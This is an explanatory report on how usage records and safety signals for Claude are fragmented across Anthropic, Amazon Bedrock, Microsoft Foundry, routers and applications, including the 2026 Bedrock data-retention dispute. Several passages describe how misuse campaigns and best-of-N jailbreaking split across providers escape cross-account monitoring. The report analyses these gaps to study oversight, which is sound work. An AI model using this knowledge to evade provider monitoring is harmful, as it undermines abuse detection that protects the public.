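# Fragmented usage data when one AI model is served through cloud resellers and API routers

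## How one model reaches users through several companies

Several companies often sell the same AI model. Anthropic, which trains the Claude language models, sells access to them directly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to their cloud customers. Services such as OpenRouter forward requests for many different models, and software companies build Claude into their own products. Each company records the requests that go through its own systems and by default does not see the others' records. This is a safety problem because evidence of a defect in the model, or of someone misusing it, can be split among several companies, and each may hold too little to recognise it.

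In this report, the developer is the company that trained the model, such as Anthropic for Claude, OpenAI for the GPT models, or Moonshot AI for the Chinese Kimi models. The host is the company that operates the system answering a given request, even if it rents the machines. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic runs Claude partly in Amazon's data centres, where Anthropic can still be the host. A reseller sells access to another company's model; it is usually a cloud provider, and usually the host too. A router forwards each request to one of several hosts or developers. First-party access means using a model through the developer's own apps or its API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests.

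Telemetry is all the records created when people use a model. Content means the prompts people send and the outputs the model returns. Metadata means other facts about a request, such as its time, its length, the account it came from and the product that made the call. A safety signal is any report, flag or count suggesting that the model is misbehaving or that someone is misusing it. Many safety signals come from classifiers, which are automatic filters that score content for signs of harm. Account data shows who pays, which is often a company with thousands of staff or customers, so it may reveal nothing about the end user, the person who typed the prompt.

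### One request, several routes

A clerk at a freight company might paste a customs form into a program and ask Claude whether the tariff codes are right. If the company has an account with Anthropic's API, the request goes straight to Anthropic, which can record the form, the answer, the time and length of the exchange, any flag from its classifiers, and the account that pays. The credentials identify only the company. The clerk's name stays in the company's own logs unless the company chooses to send an identifier.

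The freight company might prefer to buy everything through Amazon. It has been able to do so and still have Anthropic answer its requests since 11 May 2026, when Amazon's cloud division announced Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). AWS's *Claude Platform* says that the customer signs in with its Amazon credentials, Amazon puts the usage on the customer's cloud bill, and Amazon's CloudTrail service keeps an audit log. The request itself leaves Amazon's security boundary and Anthropic processes it, so Anthropic receives the customs form. Anthropic also sets the rate limits, according to its *Claude Platform on AWS*.

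Amazon Bedrock, the older service, works the other way round. Amazon runs the model there, and AWS's *Data protection*, as it stood in early June 2026, explains how. In each region where Bedrock operates, the Bedrock team owns one "deployment account" per model provider. Anthropic delivers its model to Amazon, and Bedrock copies the model and the software that runs it into that account. Anthropic has no access to the account, and so none to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and outputs. Amazon does its own abuse detection on this traffic. If the clerk's form sets off a flag, the flag arises at Amazon, and the developer learns of it only if Amazon passes it on. (From 9 June 2026 Anthropic's terms make an exception for its most capable models, which comes up below.)

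A router adds a company between the customer and the host. It has to handle the request to forward it, so it can record the content, the metadata and the freight company's account, and it knows which host it picked. The host can record the content too, but its customer is the router. The host can't identify the freight company unless the router passes on an identifier or the freight company has given the router its own credentials for that host. The router may also send two forms that the clerk submits an hour apart to different hosts.

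The clerk may never deal with any of these companies. The freight company might subscribe to customs software built on Claude. The software maker then has the clerk's login, the form and the answer, and it is the only company in the chain, apart from the clerk's employer, that is likely to know who the end user is. The next company in the chain sees a single large account belonging to the software maker. In a longer chain, an application can call a router, which calls Bedrock, which runs Anthropic's model. Four companies are then involved in one answer, and Anthropic may have no record of it.

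Another route exists only for models with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download and run. Claude's weights are not public, but those of many Kimi models are. An independent host can load open weights onto its own machines and sell access without the developer's involvement. The host can record everything that Anthropic can record on its own API, but the developer learns about this usage only if the host or a customer contacts it. When a company runs the weights on its own servers, no one else receives usage data.

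The table shows what each party can record. Whether a company stores those records depends on its terms and the customer's settings, and the customer can always keep its own logs.

| Route | Invoice from | Host | Content | Metadata | Safety flags | Paying account | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
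| Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; Amazon for sign-in, audit log and billing | Anthropic | Amazon; Anthropic sees the workspace | Customer |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon (special terms for Covered Models) | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Customer |
| Router | Router | Whichever host the router picks | Router and host | Router and host | Router or host, if it runs checks | Router; the host usually sees only the router | Customer |
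| Application | Application maker | Depends on what the maker bought | Application maker, plus any router and the host | Every company in the chain, in part | Any company in the chain that runs checks | Application maker; the next company sees the maker | Application maker |
| Independent host (open weights) | Independent host | Independent host | Independent host | Independent host | Independent host, if it runs checks | Independent host | Customer |

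The brand on the invoice does not show who runs the model. When AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it offered the model through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Customers pay Amazon for either service, so an accountant at the freight company would have to know the product names to tell who holds the content. Amazon holds it for Bedrock, and Anthropic holds it for Claude Platform on AWS. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, the services differ in who operates them and which features they have. A cloud company also doesn't always host the Claude models it sells. Anthropic's undated *Service Specific Terms* list only Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI as platforms where the cloud company hosts Claude, although Microsoft's Foundry also sells it.

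A single customer's data can also be split between Amazon and Anthropic. Claude Platform on AWS draws on a separate pool of computing capacity from both Bedrock and the direct API, and Anthropic tells customers that they can run work on more than one of these services and switch when one fails. If a freight company switches from Bedrock to one of the other two in the afternoon, Amazon will have the content of that morning's requests and Anthropic will have the evening's, and only the freight company could combine them.

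### What a company can record and what it keeps

Many customers do not want anyone to keep their content. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a company does not store content after it has answered the request. The company must still keep some metadata, if only for billing, and a classifier can still examine a prompt while the model is answering it. But the host cannot later compare an unusual prompt with earlier ones, or reread the outputs after a customer reports a fault.

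In 2026 Anthropic narrowed the zero data retention (ZDR) option for what it calls Covered Models, which carry extra retention and review rules on every platform. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the label to the "Mythos class", Anthropic's most capable line, which includes Claude Fable 5, and to later models of similar ability. From 9 June 2026, prompts and outputs for these models are kept for 30 days even where a customer had ZDR, although Anthropic lets some organisations that it has notified use Fable without retention. The content is then deleted automatically unless the safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Staff cannot read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for instance after a flag, and each access is logged.

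Anthropic holds the retained content from the direct API and Claude Platform on AWS. Content from Bedrock stays in Amazon's cloud, and content from Google's service stays in Google's. Yet the *Service Specific Terms* give Anthropic the right to retain and review data about Covered Models on the cloud platforms too, and require the customer to confirm this to the cloud provider. Anthropic can review data in another company's systems only to the extent that it has access to that data, and on Bedrock this access depends partly on the retention mode the customer has selected.

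### How much goes through each route

About half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times, the filing puts sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft at 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) gives total revenue for that half-year as $16.3 billion, so sales through the three companies came to roughly $7.8 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on an earlier, confidential version of the filing, puts sales through Amazon and Google alone at about $2.16 billion, or 47% of revenue, for the whole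 of 2025.

The 48% figure reflects who bills the customer, not how much Claude use is hidden from Anthropic. Amazon bills customers for Claude Platform on AWS, for example, but Anthropic runs the service and holds the content. That service had been open for only about seven weeks when the half-year ended, so it probably did not change the figure much, though it could matter more in later periods. Revenue is also a poor measure of requests. Reuters attributes $789 million of Anthropic's 2025 revenue to subscriptions, where the price does not rise with each question, and about $3.8 billion to customers who pay by use.

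Hindustan Times does not split the 48% among the three clouds, and a split by biller cannot isolate use through routers or applications. A router or application that buys from Anthropic falls into the other 52%, and one that buys from Bedrock falls into the 48%. The traffic may be concentrated, since Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers, which Anthropic did not name, brought in roughly a quarter of its revenue in the nine months to 30 September 2026. If some of them make applications with millions of users, a good deal of Claude's use reaches Anthropic under a handful of account names. Use of open-weight models is even harder to measure from billing, because an independent host may not owe the developer any payment that would appear in the developer's accounts.

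Large customers can leave usage records under more than one product even when they use Claude directly through Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the customers worth at least $100,000 a year used both the Claude Platform, the service for building software on Claude, and at least one of Anthropic's own apps. The share was around 30% in the last quarter of 2025.

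Cloud providers have their own commercial reasons to be careful about sharing records. Reuters estimates that they collected about 16 cents on each dollar of Claude sales in 2025, and the S-1 describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" of Anthropic. Companies in that position seem unlikely to exchange customer data freely unless a contract requires it.

### Shared faults and spread campaigns

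The gaps between these records matter when someone is looking for a shared fault, which is a defect in the model, or in the software that serves it, that causes failures in separate deployments. Suppose a new version of a model sometimes swaps the day and the month when it reads European dates. A hospital on Anthropic's API finds two wrong appointments, a law firm on Bedrock misses a deadline, and a travel agency that buys through a router makes three wrong bookings. Each blames its own staff or software, but anyone who saw all six reports together would suspect the model.

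Adding up counts is enough to find a fault like this if the counts are comparable. That requires the type of error, the model version, the date, the host and a rough number of requests per customer, but not customers' names or most of the content. The host helps to locate the defect, because errors at every host suggest a problem in the model itself, while errors at only one suggest a problem in that company's serving software. However, ordinary telemetry may not record the failure. A misuse classifier would not flag a wrong date, so the count starts with reports from customers who notice the error.

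A spread campaign is misuse by one actor who divides the work among several accounts, platforms or hosts. Suppose a fraud gang uses an Anthropic account to draft letters from an invented bank, a Bedrock account to build a web form, and a router to translate both into Polish. Each company sees an ordinary customer asking for ordinary work. The gang's few requests would not stand out among the millions in pooled counts, but links between records would expose it, such as the same bank name in the letter and the form, or the same payment card behind two accounts.

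Such links come from content and account data, which companies guard more closely than any other records. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the content isn't stored, and a router can hide the account. A scheme that pools anonymous error counts could therefore work well for shared faults but do almost nothing about the gang.

Anthropic says it introduced the Covered Model rules because reviewers need to link requests to detect some kinds of misuse. Its examples are espionage and extortion campaigns and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. With thirty days of stored content, a reviewer can compare the requests within one store. If an attacker splits the variations evenly among Anthropic, Bedrock and Google, they end up in three stores, and connecting them depends on whether Anthropic can in practice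 search the two it does not hold.

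## Amazon Bedrock and the 2026 dispute over sharing Claude data with Anthropic

Anthropic's access to content stored on Amazon Bedrock changed twice in 2026. Since at least 2024, Amazon had told Bedrock customers that model developers would not receive their prompts or outputs. On 9 June 2026, it made an exception for Claude Fable 5, requiring customers who wanted the model on Bedrock to agree to share content with Anthropic. By 1 September, Amazon had replaced this requirement with a policy of keeping and reviewing the content itself. Customer complaints were probably a major reason for the second change. The two companies' published rules still differ slightly.

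### Bedrock before June 2026

Because Anthropic could not access the deployment accounts where Amazon ran Claude, Amazon checked the traffic for abuse, using automated systems. A 2024 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes classifiers that labelled inputs and outputs by type of harm and level of confidence. Amazon then searched these results for possible violations and recurring behaviour. It did not store the prompts or outputs, and no employee read them. If the results pointed to a violation, Amazon could ask the customer about it and suspend the account if the customer would not comply. For example, Amazon might know that a freight company's account had been flagged for fraud forty times in a week but be unable to go back and read the prompts.

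On the 2024 page, Amazon also said that it might share "anonymized classifier metrics" with model providers. These could give Anthropic a safety signal without revealing any content. Amazon did not define the metrics. If they were counts by type of harm, Anthropic would have seen a jump in cyberattack flags on Bedrock, but not which customers were involved.

In the 3 June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon still reserved the right to share classifier metrics, but it had dropped the word "anonymized". On paper, this allowed Amazon to tell Anthropic which account had triggered the flags, and Anthropic could then have checked whether the same company also had a direct account. By 4 November, Amazon had removed the whole sentence about sharing metrics, at least from the copy on its European documentation site. Amazon now states there that it does not share retained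 inputs and outputs with model providers, but it neither offers to share classifier metrics nor rules it out.

Amazon probably still has the right to share them under its contract with customers, the AWS Service Terms. Clause 50.12.5 lets Amazon give a model's provider information about a customer's use of the model, as long as the information does not include content. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows the clause in the version of 15 June and lists no change to it in its comparison for 1 September. A count of classifier flags seems to fit the clause. But the clause only permits sharing, and Amazon may never do it.

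In an older version of its terms for Bedrock, Anthropic told customers that it received usage data from Amazon that excluded content, to monitor compliance with its use policy. The version of 18 August 2025, which Amazon reproduces in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, no longer has that statement in its section on customer content.

Anthropic is legally the seller of Claude on Bedrock, although Amazon sends the invoice. The 2025 terms require customers to answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the model, and to tell it promptly if they think someone has compromised their account. But without content or account-level flags, Anthropic would usually need Amazon to identify which customer to ask.

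### From sharing with Anthropic to review by Amazon

ConductAtlas compared Amazon's Service Terms of 1 June and 9 June 2026. The 1 June version already let Amazon store Bedrock inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but two days later Amazon still told customers in its documentation that Bedrock stored neither.

Fable 5 arrived on 9 June. In its launch post, AWS said customers had to select the `provider_data_share` data-retention mode before using the model on Bedrock. Anthropic required 30 days of retention and human review, and Amazon warned that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". In its short product notice, however, AWS described Bedrock as the option that keeps data within AWS.

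Amazon changed the Service Terms on the same day. A new clause, 50.12.2.2, required customers of certain Anthropic models to consent to the transfer of their content "and associated metadata" to Anthropic for abuse detection. Anthropic would process both under its data processing addendum, the agreement that governs how it handles customers' personal data. The clause does not list what the metadata includes, which matters for detecting abuse campaigns spread across several services. If the metadata identified the Amazon account, Anthropic could have matched a Bedrock customer to one of its direct customers, which it could not have done from request times and lengths alone.

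A US export directive forced the model offline three days after the launch, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Lutkus (2026) writes in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that the model was withdrawn on the evening of 12 June and returned on 1 July with the retention rule unchanged. A test by the Japanese IT company Classmethod supports Lutkus's account of the rule for Bedrock. On 5 July, the company queried Bedrock for the modes Fable 5 accepted, and the only one returned was `provider_data_share` (*I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*, 2026).

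On 15 June, while the model was offline, Amazon added clause 50.12.5.1, which covers a different kind of record. Some Anthropic products and features, such as the coding tool Claude Code, may embed metadata in the requests they send to Claude on Bedrock. Amazon may tell Anthropic which of this metadata is present so that Anthropic can attribute usage to its products. The clause applies to Anthropic's models on Bedrock generally, including those whose content Anthropic never receives. If a freight company's programmers used Claude Code through Bedrock, Anthropic could learn from this metadata that Claude Code was in use there, but not what the programmers had asked.

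That clause is meant to measure product use and mentions neither safety nor errors, but the information could help a little with a shared fault. If complaints came mainly from Claude Code users, Anthropic would want to know how much of Bedrock's traffic came from Claude Code before it blamed the product. The clause does not promise Anthropic those counts.

On 20 August, Sophia reported for Reuters that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the required 30 days of data on their own cloud infrastructure. Amazon changed its rule on 1 September, when Claude Fable 5.1 launched. AWS told customers that the new model required a different mode, `aws_review`, under which Amazon keeps prompts and outputs in its own cloud for up to 30 days and its staff may review them. Customers did not have to share data with Anthropic to use the model. In the Service Terms of the same date, Amazon deleted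 the transfer clause and warned users of Kiro, its coding tool, that Amazon may keep and review their inputs and outputs when they select certain models.

The launch post was about Fable 5.1, so it does not show when sharing ended for the original Fable 5. The deleted clause suggests that it ended on the same day. By October, AWS's *Data retention* listed both models under `aws_review`. Anthropic designated Fable 5.2 a Covered Model on 9 November. According to the 23 November version of *Data retention*, Amazon requires `aws_review` for all three models, keeps their content for up to 30 days within its own cloud, and does not share it with Anthropic.

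### How the retention modes work

Bedrock ranks its retention modes from least to most permissive. Each model has a minimum mode, and a request goes through only if the customer's mode is at least that permissive.

| Mode, from least to most permissive | What Amazon may keep | Fable 5 content shared with Anthropic in July 2026? | Fable 5 content shared in November 2026? | Fable 5 available in November 2026? |
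|---|---|---|---|---|
| `none` | Nothing | No, model blocked | No, model blocked | Only to customers with an approved exception |
| `default` | What the model's own rules allow | No, model blocked | No, model blocked | No |
| `aws_review` | Up to 30 days of content, for models that require review | Mode not offered for Fable 5 | No | Yes |
| `provider_data_share` | The same as `aws_review` | Yes, according to Amazon | No | Yes |

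Suppose a freight company has chosen `none` for its account, and its customs program sends a form to Fable 5. Bedrock first checks the setting of the project, a subdivision of the account. If the project is set to `inherit`, Bedrock uses the account's setting, which is `none`. Fable 5 requires at least `aws_review`, so Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error. Amazon neither stores the form nor passes it to Anthropic.

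Fable 5's retention rule therefore cannot override a customer's choice of zero retention unnoticed, because the customer loses access to the model. If an administrator changes the account to `aws_review`, the clerk's next request works, and Amazon may keep the form and the answer for 30 days. Other models in the account work as before. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, permits `none`, so under the November rules Amazon retains nothing from it in any account mode.

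In *Fable-5 via AWS Bedrock*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a customer reported turning data sharing on but still getting an error that the mode `default` was not available for the model. One possible cause is that Amazon managed the data-sharing setting separately for Bedrock's two entry points for requests. In Classmethod's July test, the account had `provider_data_share` at one and `inherit` at the other.

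A company can also leave its account at `none` and set a single project to `aws_review`, because Bedrock checks the project's setting before the account's. This would confine review to one team's work. However, projects exist only at the newer entry point, and Amazon's information page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model there in only one region, which serves the US government. Most companies that want Fable 5.1 must therefore change the setting for their whole account in a region or open a separate account.

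Amazon still accepts `provider_data_share` but calls it a legacy mode and treats it like `aws_review`. By Amazon's account, a customer who chose it in June and never changed it would have been sharing Fable 5 content with Anthropic in July but not in October. The customer's configuration history would show no change between those dates, so the customer could not tell from its settings alone which prompts Anthropic might have received.

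The approved exception in the table is for customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a planned system that will keep monitoring records in storage the customer controls. These customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until 31 December 2026.

### Anthropic's case for keeping content

Anthropic justifies the 30 days by arguing that some misuse shows only when someone can link requests across time and accounts. In June it cited espionage, extortion and jailbreaking as examples. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, added the theft of a customer's credentials, which is especially relevant to businesses. A thief who uses a bank's login may ask for ordinary programming help, so the theft shows only when someone compares those requests with a record of the bank's normal traffic.

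Anthropic gave a different reason in its June announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. The company said stored data would help it find and reduce false positives, which are harmless requests that its filters flag.

The reasoning is stronger than the evidence published for it. Anthropic reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, ranging from fraud to cyberattacks, but does not say how many cases it found only because it had stored the content. Without that number, readers cannot easily judge how much storing content for 30 days improves safety.

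According to Amazon's November page on abuse detection, the company keeps content from OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock for up to 30 days only if a classifier has flagged it. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it keeps all traffic. If an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt and the classifier flags most of them, the OpenAI rule preserves a good part of the attack. But if a thief uses a stolen login to ask for ordinary help, the rule preserves nothing. The case for keeping all traffic depends on how common and how serious that second kind of misuse is.

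After the September change, the argument supports the practice less well. Amazon can in principle compare stored requests from different Bedrock accounts, but its documentation mentions only "automated offline abuse detection" and does not specify whether this includes comparisons across accounts. Neither company holds the content of both a Bedrock account and a direct Anthropic account, so an actor who splits a campaign between the two would escape the comparison that Anthropic considers necessary.

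Anthropic also gave some large customers temporary zero retention, although it had just named stolen business credentials as a danger. It may have reasoned that companies with their own security teams present less risk. Classifiers still examine these customers' requests as they arrive, but neither Amazon nor Anthropic keeps content from their accounts that it could search for signs of stolen credentials being used.

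### What customers objected to

The loudest complaint was about the data boundary. In Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, the cloud security researcher Chris Farris argued that customers had paid for a neutral intermediary between themselves and the model companies. If Anthropic could read the content anyway, he wrote, Bedrock was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that Bedrock had passed many companies' legal and purchasing reviews because of the promise that model providers never saw the data, and that those reviews now had to start again.

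European customers had a more specific legal problem. Farris wrote that Anthropic had become a sub-processor, a further company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. Customers would have to amend contracts, update their records and re-examine their legal basis for each use. The June Service Terms suggest a slightly different arrangement, in which the customer instructs Amazon to transfer the data and Anthropic then processes it under its own addendum. On that reading, Anthropic works directly for the customer rather than as Amazon's subcontractor, but the customer still has to vet it.

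Farris also pointed to the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Amazon is also American and authorities could already demand its records. Sharing with Anthropic adds a second company that could receive a demand, which matters most to customers who trust one of the two more than the other. InfoQ quotes a German practitioner on Reddit who nonetheless called the June rule a "deal breaker" and expected many European companies to agree.

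The September change resolved only part of the European complaint. Amazon stores retained content in the region where it processes the request, and according to its information page for Fable 5.1, Frankfurt, Stockholm and the other European regions can reach the model only through worldwide routing. A German company's prompts could therefore be stored outside Europe for 30 days, even though Anthropic never receives them.

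For health data, the problem was a missing contract. US law requires a healthcare organisation to sign a business associate agreement with any company that handles identifiable patient records for it. Another Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ had such an agreement with Amazon and asked whether Anthropic would offer one for data it received through Bedrock. Organisations in that position had to find out whether they needed a second agreement and whether one existed. With `aws_review`, Amazon's staff may still read the records, but Anthropic no longer receives them, so this problem should largely disappear.

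Lawyers face a similar duty of confidentiality. Lutkus, a cybersecurity attorney, warned them that professional rules also require them to understand the risks of the technology they use, so they could not keep assuming that zero retention applied. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode even negotiated agreements for traffic to these models. Forrester also warned that any software supplier could switch to one of these models overnight. A hospital's data might then fall under the 30-day rule even though the hospital had never chosen Fable 5.

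Some objections were about how Amazon introduced the rule. Farris complained that security teams had no warning and that one command could change the setting for an entire account. Amazon provided a way to forbid every mode except `none` across an organisation, but the instructions were not available at launch. Changes made through the newer entry point also appeared in Amazon's audit log under a different source name, so a company's existing alerts might miss them.

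Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, but a hospital or law firm may have to keep records confidential from anyone outside an approved group, regardless of how outsiders would use them. PYMNTS cites a report of 10 June that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention terms. By September, Anthropic had acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention.

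### Where the companies' rules disagree

The most serious disagreement was over where Bedrock content went between June and August. Amazon told customers that their content would leave Amazon's boundary, and in mid-June AWS's *Data retention* described prompts and outputs as "shared with Anthropic". Yet in late July, Anthropic's instructions for Bedrock customers still said that retained data "stays in AWS". Farris suggested that both could be true if the files remained on Amazon's machines and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read them there. That would fit most of the statements, but it is hard to reconcile with Amazon's warning about the boundary and a contract clause on "transfer".

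Amazon's November documentation states that Bedrock does not share content with model providers "today" and that no one uses the permission that `provider_data_share` gives. This establishes current practice but leaves open what happened in July. The cautious conclusion is that Anthropic had permission to read Fable 5 content from Bedrock, and that both companies' rules anticipated that it would. It is not public how much Anthropic read or whether it ever held copies.

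Anthropic's description of human review also changed during those months. On 9 June, its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* said that employees could see conversations only if Anthropic's systems flagged potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and that reviewers' tools prevented copying and downloading. By late July, the description gave a flag for potential harm as one example of when review could happen. It no longer mentioned copying and downloading, but still mentioned the access log.

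Since September, Amazon's and Anthropic's published accounts have differed mainly on who reviews Bedrock content. Amazon now states that only Amazon does. As of 23 October, the general part of Anthropic's retention page still described Anthropic's own approved reviewers and access log, and the page did not separately explain how review works on Bedrock. As of July, Anthropic also had a contractual right to review Covered Model data from cloud platforms. This does not strictly contradict Amazon's rule, since a company can hold a right that it has no technical means to use. But a Bedrock customer who relied on Anthropic's page would expect Anthropic's safeguards to apply to reviews that Amazon conducts.

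The retention periods do not match either. As of 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires platforms to keep content for at least 30 days, including for Fable 5.2, while Amazon keeps it for up to 30 days. Only a period of exactly 30 days satisfies the literal wording of both. The mismatch is probably due to careless drafting, because Anthropic's retention page simply gives 30 days.

Anthropic's November page is also inconsistent about exceptions. In June, Anthropic's *Covered Models* ruled out zero retention wherever customers could use these models. The November version repeats that sentence but later offers temporary zero retention to eligible customers. Amazon's documentation is clearer about the exception, since an approved account sees `none` among the retention modes the model accepts.

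Amazon's own pages differ on how much customer content its staff may read. Amazon tells Fable customers on its retention page that it may review their content "on any request", but on its abuse-detection page it limits possible human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from these two pages whether Amazon employees might read an unflagged patient note.

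### What Anthropic could see of Bedrock traffic

| Period in 2026 | Fable content from Bedrock | Content from older Claude models | Information without content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Model not yet released | None | Classifier metrics and other usage information, if Amazon chose to share them |
| 9–12 June | Available to Anthropic for 30 days, according to Amazon | None | Other usage information, if Amazon chose to share it |
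| 12 June–1 July | No new requests while the model was offline | None | From 15 June, also which Anthropic product metadata a request contained |
| 1 July–31 August | Available to Anthropic for 30 days, according to Amazon | None | Usage information and product metadata, if Amazon chose to share them |
| Since 1 September | None | None | Probably the same; Amazon's documentation no longer mentions classifier metrics |

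Anthropic could thus have seen Bedrock content for about nine weeks, and only from its newest models. A company that used only Claude Opus 4.8 throughout the year never shared content with Anthropic through Bedrock. If an older model had started to swap days and months in European dates, the June rule would have given Anthropic no additional examples to examine. For Fable 5, the rule might have let Anthropic compare a fault reported by one customer with other customers' recent outputs. However, the stated purpose of the review was to detect misuse, and no published rule committed Anthropic to searching for ordinary errors.

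The June rule would have helped more with a fraud gang that used Fable 5 both on Bedrock and through Anthropic's API. During those nine weeks, Anthropic could in principle have found the name of the same invented bank in both sets of prompts. Since September it can search only the prompts sent through its own API. Amazon may find the gang's Bedrock account, and clause 50.12.5 probably allows it to tell Anthropic that the account exists and has set off flags. But if the bank's name appeared only in the prompts, Amazon could not share it under that clause, which excludes content.

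## Microsoft and Google: who holds the records on their clouds

Microsoft's cloud customers can buy OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models through Microsoft Foundry and pay for both on one Azure bill. Microsoft runs the GPT models and holds the records of their use, while Anthropic runs Claude and holds most of the records for it. Google's arrangement for Claude is closer to Amazon Bedrock's, because Google runs the model. But Google still tells customers they must share their Claude Fable 5 data with Anthropic, a condition Amazon dropped in September 2026.

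### How Microsoft monitors OpenAI's models

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and sells them in a group called Azure Direct Models. According to its April 2026 documentation, Microsoft checks this group for abuse by first running classifiers on prompts and outputs, which sort harmful text or images by type and assign a severity level. A second system looks for patterns in each customer's use and scores how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate, so repeated attempts to jailbreak the model raise the score.

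When these systems flag a customer's requests, Microsoft may take a sample for review. Another AI model normally reviews the sample, and the monitoring system does not store the prompts and outputs it checks. A Microsoft employee may take over if the automated review is unavailable or gives a low-confidence result in a complex case. The employee needs a manager's approval for temporary access and must use a secured workstation. If the customer's resources are in the European Economic Area, the employee must be there too.

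If the reviews confirm enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend customers who do neither, or whose abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

This procedure is better at catching one persistent offender than a campaign spread across several accounts. According to the May 2026 version of Microsoft's data page for these models, the company separates the content it stores for human review by customer resource, and reviewers look up individual requests by their ID. If a fraud gang opened three Azure accounts and asked for one ordinary-looking bank letter from each, no single account would show a pattern, and Microsoft does not describe any search across customers that would connect them.

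Microsoft no longer publishes a retention period for the stored content. In 2024, its *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* said that Microsoft kept all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, but Microsoft later removed that sentence. Simon (2025) asked on Microsoft's forum whether the rule still applied, in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, and a Microsoft moderator replied in February 2025 that content was still kept for up to 30 days. That is the best available figure, but it rests on a forum answer. It is unclear whether Microsoft still stores all traffic or only what its systems flag.

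Customers with confidential data can apply for "modified abuse monitoring". If Microsoft approves, it stops storing their prompts and outputs for abuse monitoring, and its employees do not review them. An AI model may still review content as requests arrive. If the model finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the account or ask the customer to turn human review back on. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate with this option. Customers can confirm that storage is off by checking that the `ContentLogging` setting is `false`.

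As of June 2026, Microsoft offered the exemption only to customers and partners that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme, and it warned that some advanced models might have stricter conditions. A gang with a new account would probably struggle to qualify, but a thief who used a hospital's stolen login would benefit from any exemption the hospital already had.

Microsoft says that OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts or outputs, and that the Azure models do not interact with any service OpenAI operates. Microsoft does not say whether it gives OpenAI classifier results or counts of flags, and an unpublished agreement could provide for either. If an OpenAI model made the same error for fifty Azure customers, OpenAI might depend on Microsoft or the customers to report it.

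### Claude in Microsoft Foundry

Anthropic's list of platforms where the cloud company hosts Claude does not include Foundry, where Claude became generally available at the end of June (Virtualization Review, 2026). Microsoft confirmed in its launch post that Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor", meaning that Anthropic runs the model and handles the data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* contains the same statement.

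This was a change for Microsoft, which had told customers in March 2025 that it hosted everything on its AI platforms on its own servers, had no live connection to the model developers, and shared no logs or content with them. A company that approved the platform on those grounds would have to review its approval before using Claude.

Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes Foundry's two hosting options as of 26 November 2026. Under "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic runs Claude on Azure infrastructure and stores retained content there, including content that its safety systems flag for Anthropic to review. Anthropic keeps records that contain no prompts or outputs on its own systems outside Azure, including safety classifier scores, identifiers, and usage and billing data. Under "Hosted on Anthropic", Claude runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. The Fable and Mythos models in Foundry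 are available only under this option.

A customer can switch between Azure hosting and Anthropic's infrastructure with little visible change. Foundry defaults to Azure for models that have both options, but some features, such as code execution, work only on Anthropic's infrastructure. A freight company that needs one of these features creates a new deployment and enters the deployment's name in its customs program. If the new deployment belongs to the same Foundry resource, the web address and login stay the same, but the content now goes to Anthropic's infrastructure instead of Azure.

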